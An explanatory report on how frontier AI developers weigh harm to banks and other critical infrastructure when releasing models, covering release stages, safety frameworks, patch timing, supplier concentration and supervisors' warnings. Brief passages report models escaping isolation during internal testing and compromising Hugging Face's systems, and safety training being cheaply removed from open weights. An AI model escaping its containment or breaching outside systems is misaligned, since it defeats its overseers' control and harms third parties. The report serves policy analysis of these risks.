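# How AI developers weigh effects on finance and other critical infrastructure when releasing frontier models

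## What is a release decision, and why does it matter to banks and other essential services?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. A few companies build them, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States. The newest models can find flaws in the kind of software that banks, hospitals and power companies run on. In a release decision, a developer chooses whether to offer such a model outside the company, to whom, and with what safeguards.

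*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls a release decision a deployment decision and places it late in a longer process. The developer identifies the risks, estimates them, and then judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it should add safeguards and assess the model again. If the risks are still unacceptable, it should halt the launch or recall the model.

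Terminology varies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "release" to mean giving others access to a model such as GPT-5, and "deployment" to mean putting a finished product such as ChatGPT into use. The distinction matters little to a bank with an undiscovered flaw in its payment software, because both give more people access to the model's abilities.

### The stages of release

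Release usually happens in steps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from systems a company keeps for itself to models whose weights, data and code are available to anyone. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most launches fall at one of four points on this spectrum.

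| Stage | Users | Safeguards | Monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own software agents | The company sets and lifts them as it likes | Complete, if the company keeps logs | Immediate |
| Limited release | Organisations the developer picks | The developer can set them partner by partner | Use normally passes through systems the developer can watch | The developer can drop one partner or all |
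| General availability | Any customer who accepts the terms | A standard set, which the developer can tighten at any time | The same route, with far more traffic | Possible, at a cost to customers who rely on the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Any holder can remove them | None | Impossible |

Internal use belongs on the list because models can already do damage there. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited use by its own staff in ways that its tests had missed, and that it had paused access. The damage can also reach outside firms. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that escaped their isolation during internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November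 2026) now has separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how AI companies decide on internal use than about their public launches, even though the most advanced systems often run internally first.

Anthropic chose limited release for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Limited release is cautious in that fewer people can use the model, but the safeguards may be looser. A bank's security team that wants to attack its own systems, to find the holes before a criminal does, needs a model that will help with attacks, and the standard filters might block that help. Anthropic (2026) keeps an October 2024 plan for this situation on its policy page. The company would vet a partner for trustworthiness and for the benefit of the intended use, and the vetting would make up for the adjusted safeguards, so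 much of the protection would depend on the choice of partner.

At general availability, the developer gives up that choice but keeps most of its other controls if it hosts the model itself. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a host can monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. It can also cut off a whole class of users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Withdrawing access prevents further use of the model, but an attacker who has already used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw.

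A developer that releases a model's weights openly loses all of these controls at once. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, remove its refusals and pass on the result. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. They also conclude that a safety test of the original model reveals little about the altered copies, which nobody has to test before using them.

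A single model can pass through several of these stages, and the time between them varies widely, as the dates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) show. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 became downloadable 264 days after its announcement. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately and released the weights eleven days later, in July 2026. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had no interval between stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a staged release lets developers and defenders watch uptake at each step. Many people who can download Kimi K3 still cannot run it, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. The need for that much hardware is less likely to stop a well-funded criminal group or a hostile state.

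### Who decides, and what they write down

A few people inside the company make the release decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The committee seems to be more than a formality. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. It is harder for outsiders to see who does the underlying assessment. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its catastrophic-risk team among other teams. In a statement included in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026),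 the company replied that it had not disbanded the team.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must approve the assessment themselves when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

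Three kinds of document record all this. The first is the safety framework, the developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and choosing safeguards. Both policies just described are examples. METR, an organisation that studies AI risk, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published one. Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and it can hold a model back even where the text does not require it. OpenAI has a second framework alongside its main one, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

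A developer gives each model a risk rating under its own framework. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings describe what a model is capable of, and each requires safeguards. OpenAI's rule in April 2025 was that it would not deploy a High model until safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and that a Critical model needed such safeguards even during development. A model can carry the top rating and still reach customers, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in September 2026. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies stop when a model crosses a threshold, while others add protections. A bank that compares two developers' ratings may therefore be comparing different things.

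In a system card, a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to publishing such details "when a model launches". Anthropic also publishes broader Risk Reports every three to six months, rather than with each model. So a bank or hospital without special access will usually read about a model's dangers on the day it is released, when it is too late to prepare.

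### Critical infrastructure and systemic effects

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as payments, power, water and hospitals. People cannot put off using these services for long, and the services depend on one another. A hospital needs electricity, the electricity company needs to pay its suppliers, and both may run software from the same vendor. Harm that starts at one firm can therefore spread to others through shared suppliers, financial links or lost confidence. It is called a systemic effect when it spreads this way until it affects a whole sector.

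The oldest example is the bank run, and simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to predict. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £95 million and has £100 million in assets: £10 million in cash and £90 million in loans that borrowers will repay in full over the coming years. The bank is sound because its assets exceed its debts. But if it has to sell the loans quickly, buyers will pay only 80p for each £1 of loans.

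Now depositors withdraw £30 million. The bank pays out its £10 million of cash and raises the other £20 million by selling loans worth £25 million. It has £65 million of loans left and owes £65 million, so its cushion has gone. If depositors withdraw any more, the bank will not have enough to repay those who wait. A depositor who expects others to take out more than £30 million therefore does best to withdraw before them, even if he thinks the loans are good. When enough depositors reason this way, the bank fails even though its loans were sound.

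The failure can then spread to a second bank. If that bank holds the same kind of loans, the first bank's hurried sales lower their price and shrink the second bank's cushion too. Or its depositors may withdraw their money because they can't tell whether it has the same problem. A week earlier, an examiner would have found more assets than debts at both banks.

Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and markets, work in two ways. Firm-level, or microprudential, supervision checks whether each bank has enough capital and cash, and decent controls. System-wide, or macroprudential, supervision looks at what the banks have in common, such as the same loans, the same lenders or the same software supplier. The Bank of England does both, through separate committees. The two can conflict. When prices fall, an examiner may reasonably want one bank to sell its loans and build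 up cash. But if every bank does this at once, prices fall further and they all end up weaker.

A bank can test its own defences against a new frontier model and pass, but still be in trouble if the model helps someone break a program that half the sector uses. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised this system-wide risk with governments in August 2026 as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. According to the summary of his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to "undermine market confidence system-wide". Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported that Bailey linked the danger to the sector's dependence on a handful of technology providers. He was warning about what could happen, and did not claim that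 any release had yet shaken confidence across the system.

Developers also use the word "systemic", but in a different sense. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, systemic risks include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A theft of more than $1 billion from one large bank would qualify even if the bank absorbed the loss and no other firm was affected. In the run above, the second bank's trouble came from falling prices and doubt, and that harm is harder to count as damage from a single incident.

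### Who gains and who pays

A developer that releases a model earns revenue, wins customers from its rivals and learns from how people use the model, but others bear some of the costs. Once attackers can find software flaws faster, every bank has to repair its software faster, whether or not it bought access to the model. If a repair comes too late, the bank, its customers and perhaps the customers of other banks bear the losses. Economists call these costs externalities because they fall on those who had no part in the decision. The developer risks its reputation and possibly lawsuits, but it has little reason to count the other costs unless someone makes it do so or it chooses to.

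Competition makes release decisions harder. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument has merit, since a bank gains little from one company's restraint if another releases a comparable model a month later. But it also suits a company that wants to release its model. Anthropic seems to recognize the temptation to overuse the argument, because it requires the board and the Trust to approve any assessment that relies heavily on it.

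Outsiders can also lose when a developer holds a model back. A model that can help a thief find a flaw in a bank's systems can also help the bank's engineers find it first, and a hospital without access to the model cannot use it for defence. So a developer that ignored outsiders could release a model too late as well as too early, or give access to the wrong partners.

In other dangerous industries, regulators rather than companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Banks have also long been subject to outside control, because a run can spread beyond the bank that took the risk. Outside control of frontier models is much weaker. Bailey wrote that "many jurisdictions do not have the protocols in place" to manage the models' development,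 release and deployment (quoted in The National, 2026). Much therefore depends on the developers. When they decide whether to launch a model, do they consider harm to a whole sector, or only what one user might do with it? How closely does the rating they give a model determine who can use it? And which of the people who would be affected do they consult first?

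## How can one model's release disrupt a whole sector?

A new model could disrupt a whole sector in four main ways. It could help attackers exploit flaws in software that many firms share. It could force firms to repair software so quickly that the repairs cause outages. It could leave many firms dependent on the same few AI and cloud suppliers. And it could lead many firms to make the same trading, lending or fraud-control decision at once.

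### Attacks on shared software

Banks buy much of their software from the same vendors, and much of that software depends on the same operating systems and open-source libraries (free code that programmers build into their own products). A flaw in any of these affects every bank that runs it. Finding a serious flaw used to take a specialist a long time, which kept the number found manageable. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

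To use a flaw, an attacker must write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), adapt it to the target, and move through the target's network to something worth stealing or breaking. Frontier models can help at each step. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a hard exercise in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions without its original code). The model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete the exercise, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

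Attackers can reverse engineer any patch, or software repair, by comparing the program before and after it to see which part changed. They can then target firms that have not installed the patch. This used to take long enough that a bank could test the patch properly first. Current models can reportedly cut the time between the first use of an exploit and its widespread, automated use from weeks to hours, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, a July 2026 note from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. A bank may therefore need longer to test and install a patch than an attacker needs to build an exploit from it.

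A made-up example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose 400 banks run a flawed program, and each day 5% of those still unpatched install the fix. If N banks start out exposed and a share p of the remainder install the fix each day, the number still exposed after t days is:

E(t) = N × (1 − p)ᵗ

If 400 banks share a flaw and 5% of those still exposed install the fix each day, 380 are exposed after one day and about 86 after 30 days (400 × 0.95³⁰). An attacker who is ready in a day rather than a month therefore finds more than four times as many targets. A second flaw of the same kind would only double the number of openings, so in this example a faster attack does more harm than an extra flaw. To get down to 86 exposed banks after one day, 79% of the banks would have to install the fix that day.

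The number of flaws still matters, because a bank with more repairs to make will take longer over each one. If the daily rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, about 187 banks would remain exposed after 30 days. The formula also treats all banks alike, but those with old or complicated systems tend to patch last. And an exposed bank may have other defences that stop the attack.

Once an exploit works at one bank, an attacker can automate it and try it at hundreds. The disruption can then spread to banks that nobody attacked. Liz Oakes described how this happens in a speech that the Bank of England published. An outage can stop a bank from making payments or from handing over collateral, the assets it pledges as security. It may miss a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral. The firms waiting for that money may then run short themselves, and worried customers may start to withdraw their deposits.

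Defenders can reduce this risk by using the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and a limited release gives them a head start. That head start may be short. The Bank of England cited evidence that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, and it expected access restrictions to delay misuse rather than prevent it. Cost also holds back poorer attackers for now, but running a model of a given ability has been getting cheaper.

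Attackers must also get past the people who watch a network for intruders. The AI Security Institute's tests in the July report had no such defenders, so they did not establish that a model could reliably break into a well-guarded bank. The Bank of England told firms not to count on that limit lasting. The November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported further growth in capabilities, particularly in AI agents and open-weight models.

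The European Systemic Risk Board expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but to be at a disadvantage until then. An attacker needs one overlooked flaw, while a bank has to find and fix all the serious ones, including those in software it did not write and cannot change.

### Repairs that cause outages

A model can cause this kind of disruption even if no criminal ever uses it. When defenders receive a powerful model, they find flaws that somebody has to repair. Palo Alto Networks, a US security company, usually issues fixes for fewer than five publicly recorded vulnerabilities a month. In May 2026 it fixed 26, most of them found by frontier models scanning its code. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The Bank of England, which collected these figures, concluded that the flow of repairs could itself become a systemic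 risk.

To patch a flaw, a bank's staff have to check that it is real, judge how serious it is and find every system that contains it. They then have to test the fix against all the other programs that exchange data with those systems, and install it without interrupting payments. If they rush any of these steps, they may break something that was working.

Installing more fixes can cause many more outages, even if each fix is no riskier than before. Suppose, for illustration, that each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage at the bank that installs it. If 400 banks each install ten fixes a month, about four of them will have an outage that month. If they each install 200, a twentyfold increase like Mozilla's, about 73 will. This assumes that they test every fix as carefully as before, which they would struggle to do.

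A bad fix does more damage when it comes from a shared vendor, because many firms receive it at about the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The European Systemic Risk Board calls it the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. The incident shows that a routine update can disrupt many industries at once, although it involved no attacker or frontier model.

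Banks usually install a fix on a few machines first and wait to see if anything breaks. They can also automate their tests and keep a way to undo the change. But the other machines remain exposed in the meantime, and waiting to avoid an outage is itself risky if exploits arrive within hours. Banks have traditionally dealt with this tradeoff by fixing the most serious flaws first and leaving the rest. That works less well against a model that can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack.

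Small banks may find it hardest to keep up with the pace of patching. They often have simpler systems and rely on vendors for much of the work, but they have fewer specialists to install the vendors' fixes. A developer has some influence over the pace through how many flaws it reports at once and how much help it sends with them. In a limited release, it can also choose partners who will repair shared software before everyone else has to rush to patch.

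### Dependence on a few suppliers

Banks increasingly rely on outside companies for AI models, the cloud computing that runs those models, and security software. A supplier may have an outage or a break-in, or it may shut down a service as a precaution to protect its customers' data. In each case, many banks lose a service they need on the same day, even if their own systems are working properly.

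Reliance on a shared supplier can make simultaneous outages far more likely than coincidence would. Suppose each of 400 banks has a 1% chance of an outage on any given day, so that four are down on average. If the outages are independent, the chance that 20 or more banks fail on the same day is less than one in 100 million. Now suppose all 400 rely on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing each day, and that they go down only when it does. The average is still four banks a day, but all 400 fail together on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days. An examiner who looked at any single bank would find the same 1% risk in both cases.

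Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes. How far a break-in at a supplier spreads depends on the supplier's market share, as the European Systemic Risk Board points out, and on how easily customers can switch. Payment systems and clearing systems, which settle what firms owe one another after a trade, are especially hard to replace. Customers may have a second card from another bank if their own bank's card system fails, but a second bank is little help if the system that moves money between banks fails.

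A new model can add to this dependence even when it works well. In the Bank of England's most favourable scenario, defenders stay ahead of attackers but may rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix flaws in their systems. A bank that reorganises its security around one model is then vulnerable if it loses access. Some users have already lost access. After the US order of June 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's models, the company suspended the affected models for all customers to ensure compliance, according to the European Systemic Risk Board. This effectively halted Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders.

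Supervisors had begun to measure the dependence before Mythos Preview appeared. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025) published a report on monitoring AI in finance, with a case study on the suppliers behind generative AI. It found heavy reliance on a small number of companies for specialised hardware, cloud computing and ready-trained models, and it proposed indicators of four things:

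- **Criticality:** how badly a firm's important services would suffer without the supplier.
- **Concentration:** how much of the market depends on the same few companies.
- **Substitutability:** how easily a firm could replace the supplier.
- **Systemic relevance:** how much the supplier's failure would matter to the financial system as a whole.

A cloud company could be critical to one bank but easy to replace, or matter little to any one bank while serving hundreds. Authorities still lack enough data to tell these cases apart. The Financial Stability Board described their monitoring as at an early stage, with gaps in the data and no standard way to classify what they find. In the EU, registers of banks' technology suppliers may miss companies further down the chain, such as a supplier's own suppliers, and some institutions do not have to keep a register.

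In his August 2026 letter to the G20, Andrew Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system. He too pointed to "highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He wrote that banks and their technology suppliers should prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to the extract in CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*.

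Bailey also asked governments to act before a model reaches the market. He warned that many of them lack protocols for developing, releasing and deploying frontier models, and urged them to make supporting safe and responsible release a priority, according to the press release from the Financial Stability Board (2026). PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reads this as a call to move safety controls "further upstream", from the banks that use a model to the developer that releases it. The board said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate. It has since finished a set of 12 sound practices on AI, but these cover how financial firms adopt AI and don't address a developer's decision to release a model.

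Spare capacity reduces the harm when a supplier fails. A bank can keep a second supplier, or a basic stand-in service that handles essential payments while the main one is down. It can also practise a "bare metal" recovery, which means rebuilding its systems from empty machines. Bailey asked for this ability in his letter, and the Bank of England has raised whether to expect it for the most important services. However, a second supplier may give less protection than it seems to if both suppliers rent their computers from the same cloud company.

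Recovery is harder when data is wrong than when it is missing. The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, includes a scenario in which an attacker overwrites financial data. A bank can restart a payment system that has stopped and process the queued payments, but if someone has altered the balances, it must first find out when the changes began and which backup is still accurate. Meanwhile, other banks may have made payments based on the false figures. A copy that updates every second doesn't protect against this, because it copies the false figures too.

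### Similar models, similar decisions

A decision that is sensible for one firm can do damage when everyone makes it at once, as with the hurried sale of loans in a bank run. If many trading firms ask the same model how to respond to bad news, or use different models with similar training, they may all try to sell at the same moment. This could happen even if each firm's risk department had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing wrong with its advice.

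Lending could follow the same pattern. If most banks in a region used one model to assess restaurant loans, and its developer replaced it with a more pessimistic version, those banks would all cut their lending in the same week. A restaurant turned down by one of them would be turned down by the others too. Some restaurants would close for lack of credit, and the closures would then look like evidence that the model was right. Fraud controls could also fail at many banks at once. If every bank's model misses the same trick, a thief who learns it at one bank can use it at all of them. If the models all mistake an honest customer for a thief, that customer may have no way to pay the rent.

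This channel has the least evidence behind it. According to the Bank of England, trading firms so far use more autonomous AI mainly for research, programming help and surveillance, and seldom let it trade by itself. The Bank describes its concerns outside cyber risk as less immediate and in some cases more speculative. It is working with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub on Project Logos, which will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market so that central banks can study how the models behave together.

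The Bank is also studying AI agents that make payments for customers, which could cause trouble by increasing the speed and scale of money flows. If millions of customers told their agents to keep their savings somewhere safe, the agents could respond to a rumour about one bank by emptying it faster than a queue of human depositors would.

The main protection is variety in firms' decisions. Two firms that use the same model can still decide differently if they give it different data, instructions and limits. Firms can also require a person to approve large decisions, and stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. Banning firms from using the same model would be hard to justify, since a bank may do better with the best available model than with a worse one chosen for variety. But supervisors would need to know which firms use which models for which decisions, which is difficult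 because their data has gaps.

### Feared and observed harm

The supervisors' accounts of a sector-wide crisis are hypothetical. The European Systemic Risk Board wrote three scenarios and did not estimate how likely any of them is. In the mildest, which is perhaps the most instructive, criminals use frontier models against small banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Some crypto companies go bankrupt, but most of the banks suffer only minor losses, and only one fails. Customers of other small banks then move their deposits to larger ones because they fear theirs will fail next. Credit-rating agencies downgrade the small banks, and more money leaves. In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a model and attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information to frighten the public. It then leaks the model so that criminals can attack too.

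The Bank of England also considered three scenarios. In the best case, the backlog of unpatched flaws stays stable and the financial system only has to cope with constant patching. In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but harm reaches them through small suppliers, shared software, or energy and telecoms companies. In the worst case, the backlog grows sharply, attackers strike several firms at once, and suppliers cannot help all their customers simultaneously. In all three scenarios, the Bank expects that banks will need to patch much faster and more often, and will therefore make more mistakes.

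The effects observed so far are narrower than disruption of a whole sector. Frontier models have found large numbers of real flaws, vendors have issued far more fixes, and at least one early-access programme for defenders has stopped at short notice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says attackers already use AI. But most cyber incidents in finance have so far affected only the institution they hit, and the European Systemic Risk Board acknowledges that data on how the newest models perform outside tests is limited.

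Official risk levels are therefore based on expert judgement rather than a count of damage. The European Systemic Risk Board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). In a Bank of England survey from before the newest models were announced, 82% of respondents already named a cyberattack among their top five risks to the UK financial system.

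Exercises may provide better evidence. The Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 stress test of how well firms keep their services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which the financial authorities practise coordinating their response to several cyber incidents at once. These exercises will test only how firms and officials respond to an attack the organisers have imagined, so they cannot show how likely a particular model is to make such an attack possible.

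### Power, water and hospitals

The first three channels also apply to other essential services, and old software may make the first one worse. A power station or a hospital scanner can stay in use for decades, and its operator may be unable to switch it off for a repair or may depend on a manufacturer that no longer supports it. If 400 such operators shared a flaw and only 1% of those still exposed fixed it each day, about 296 would remain exposed after a month, compared with 86 of the banks in the earlier example. Hurried repairs are also more dangerous where software controls physical equipment, because a missed hospital treatment can't be reversed the next day, as a mistaken payment often can. The fourth channel matters less because a water company has no depositors who can all withdraw at once, although similar AI systems could still make the same mistake at many sites. The Bank of England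 warned that disruption in energy or telecoms could quickly spread to banks, so a developer that consulted only banks about a launch would miss some of the ways the launch could harm them.

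## Do developers' safety frameworks count harm to a whole sector?

Developers' safety frameworks only partly count harm to a whole sector. OpenAI counts very large economic losses as severe harm, and Anthropic counts the destabilisation of global systems. But neither company commits to estimating how harm would spread from one bank to the next. Both mainly assess what a single model can do and whether its safeguards are strong enough.

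### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A financial crisis could cost that much without injuring anyone, so the definition can cover harm to a sector. But even ten times the estimated Fortune 500 losses from the CrowdStrike failure would fall below the threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with smaller harms by other means.

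The definition helps OpenAI decide which abilities to track. It tracks three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, an ability must be one that OpenAI can measure and that has a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

A cyberattack fits these criteria better than a slow loss of confidence. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, because the risks did not fit its criteria and many needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". OpenAI still bans political manipulation under other rules. But a false rumour that starts a bank run works by persuasion, so the framework leaves out one way a model could harm the financial system.

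OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI is concerned that attacks would become so numerous that attackers gained an advantage over defenders.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI mentions military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure as possible targets, but not banks, payment systems or hospitals.

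If a model is rated High, OpenAI's rules require it to protect the model from theft and to have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before using it internally on a large scale. To prevent misuse, OpenAI can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor users and stop misuse in time, or give access only to people it trusts. If a model is rated Critical, the rules require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

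A rating can therefore block a release, but only until OpenAI's leadership accepts the safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without waiting for its advice. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but OpenAI has in mind experts on a hazard such as biology rather than the organisations that would suffer the harm.

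In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, it had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the 2025 threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

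The changes OpenAI described in August would do little to bring sector-wide harm into its safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised closer monitoring, better-behaved models and stronger isolation of the computers on which it trains them. These steps could prevent another escape like the one that hit Hugging Face, which would help banks too. But OpenAI wouldn't learn from them how many banks use the same software. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working in late September on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

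### Anthropic's move to overall risk reports

Anthropic gives no figure for deaths or financial losses in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. It describes catastrophic risks as risks of the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A collapse of the world's financial system would surely count, but a week-long failure of one country's payment system might not.

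The policy has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- **New weapons:** a model can replace the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind.
- **Sabotage:** people rely heavily on a model that has enough access and independence to make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
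- **Automated research:** a model can do the work of large, top research teams or greatly speed it up. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

None of Anthropic's thresholds concerns cyberattacks. For both weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. At the sabotage threshold, it promises to report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them. The automated research threshold would require much more, including logs of all critical AI development work and at least one outside reviewer.

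Until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place if a model crossed a threshold, and Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause and put more weight on Risk Reports. In these, Anthropic judges the overall risk by considering its models' abilities, the likely threats and its safeguards together, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The thresholds remain, but each now has one list of measures for Anthropic and a more demanding one for the whole industry.

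Anthropic attributed the change partly to its experience with biology tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove it was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive. Such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

The company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt governments and rivals to act together, but this mostly did not happen. It doubted that it could put the strongest safeguards in place alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

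The change drew criticism for weakening Anthropic's promises. Williams and Freund, two researchers writing for GovAI, which studies AI governance, were at first rather negative. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they worried that the company was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic also still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

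Williams and Freund became more positive on closer study. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival lacked similar ones. It also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They concluded that it was better to admit the limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. That seems right, but a bank can't plan around a report explaining why Anthropic went ahead, as it could have with a firm promise to pause.

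In version 3.0, Anthropic also removed the policy's references to cyber operations, an ability it had kept under "active assessment" but never made a formal category. It gave no reason in the new policy. Williams and Freund suggested that the company may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two months later, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, so the company does weigh dangers that its policy does not list.

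The new format leaves room for sector-wide harm. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report how it chose the threats it assessed, and the four thresholds are only the minimum. The company could add an attack on payment systems, but it is not required to. Anthropic selects outside reviewers for their knowledge of testing AI models, so they need not know anything about banking. It must use them only if its board of trustees asks, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

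### Google DeepMind, and the policies compared

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The framework organises its safeguards around Critical Capability Levels, which identify the threats that call for the strictest governance and safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

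When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case arguing that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A "corporate governance body" must approve the case before the model becomes generally available, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, so reaching a critical level can delay a launch. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomed the tracked levels and a stricter security standard. But it found the new governance section thin and judged that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

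Anthropic and OpenAI define harm quite differently, but they leave out much the same things:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Not among the thresholds | "Critical systems", with military and industrial examples but no banks, payments or hospitals |
| Economic loss | No figure; it would have to destabilise global systems | Counts from hundreds of billions of dollars |
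| Spread between firms | No duty to assess it | No duty to assess it |
| Consulting outsiders | Required in a few cases, with experts on AI testing | Optional |
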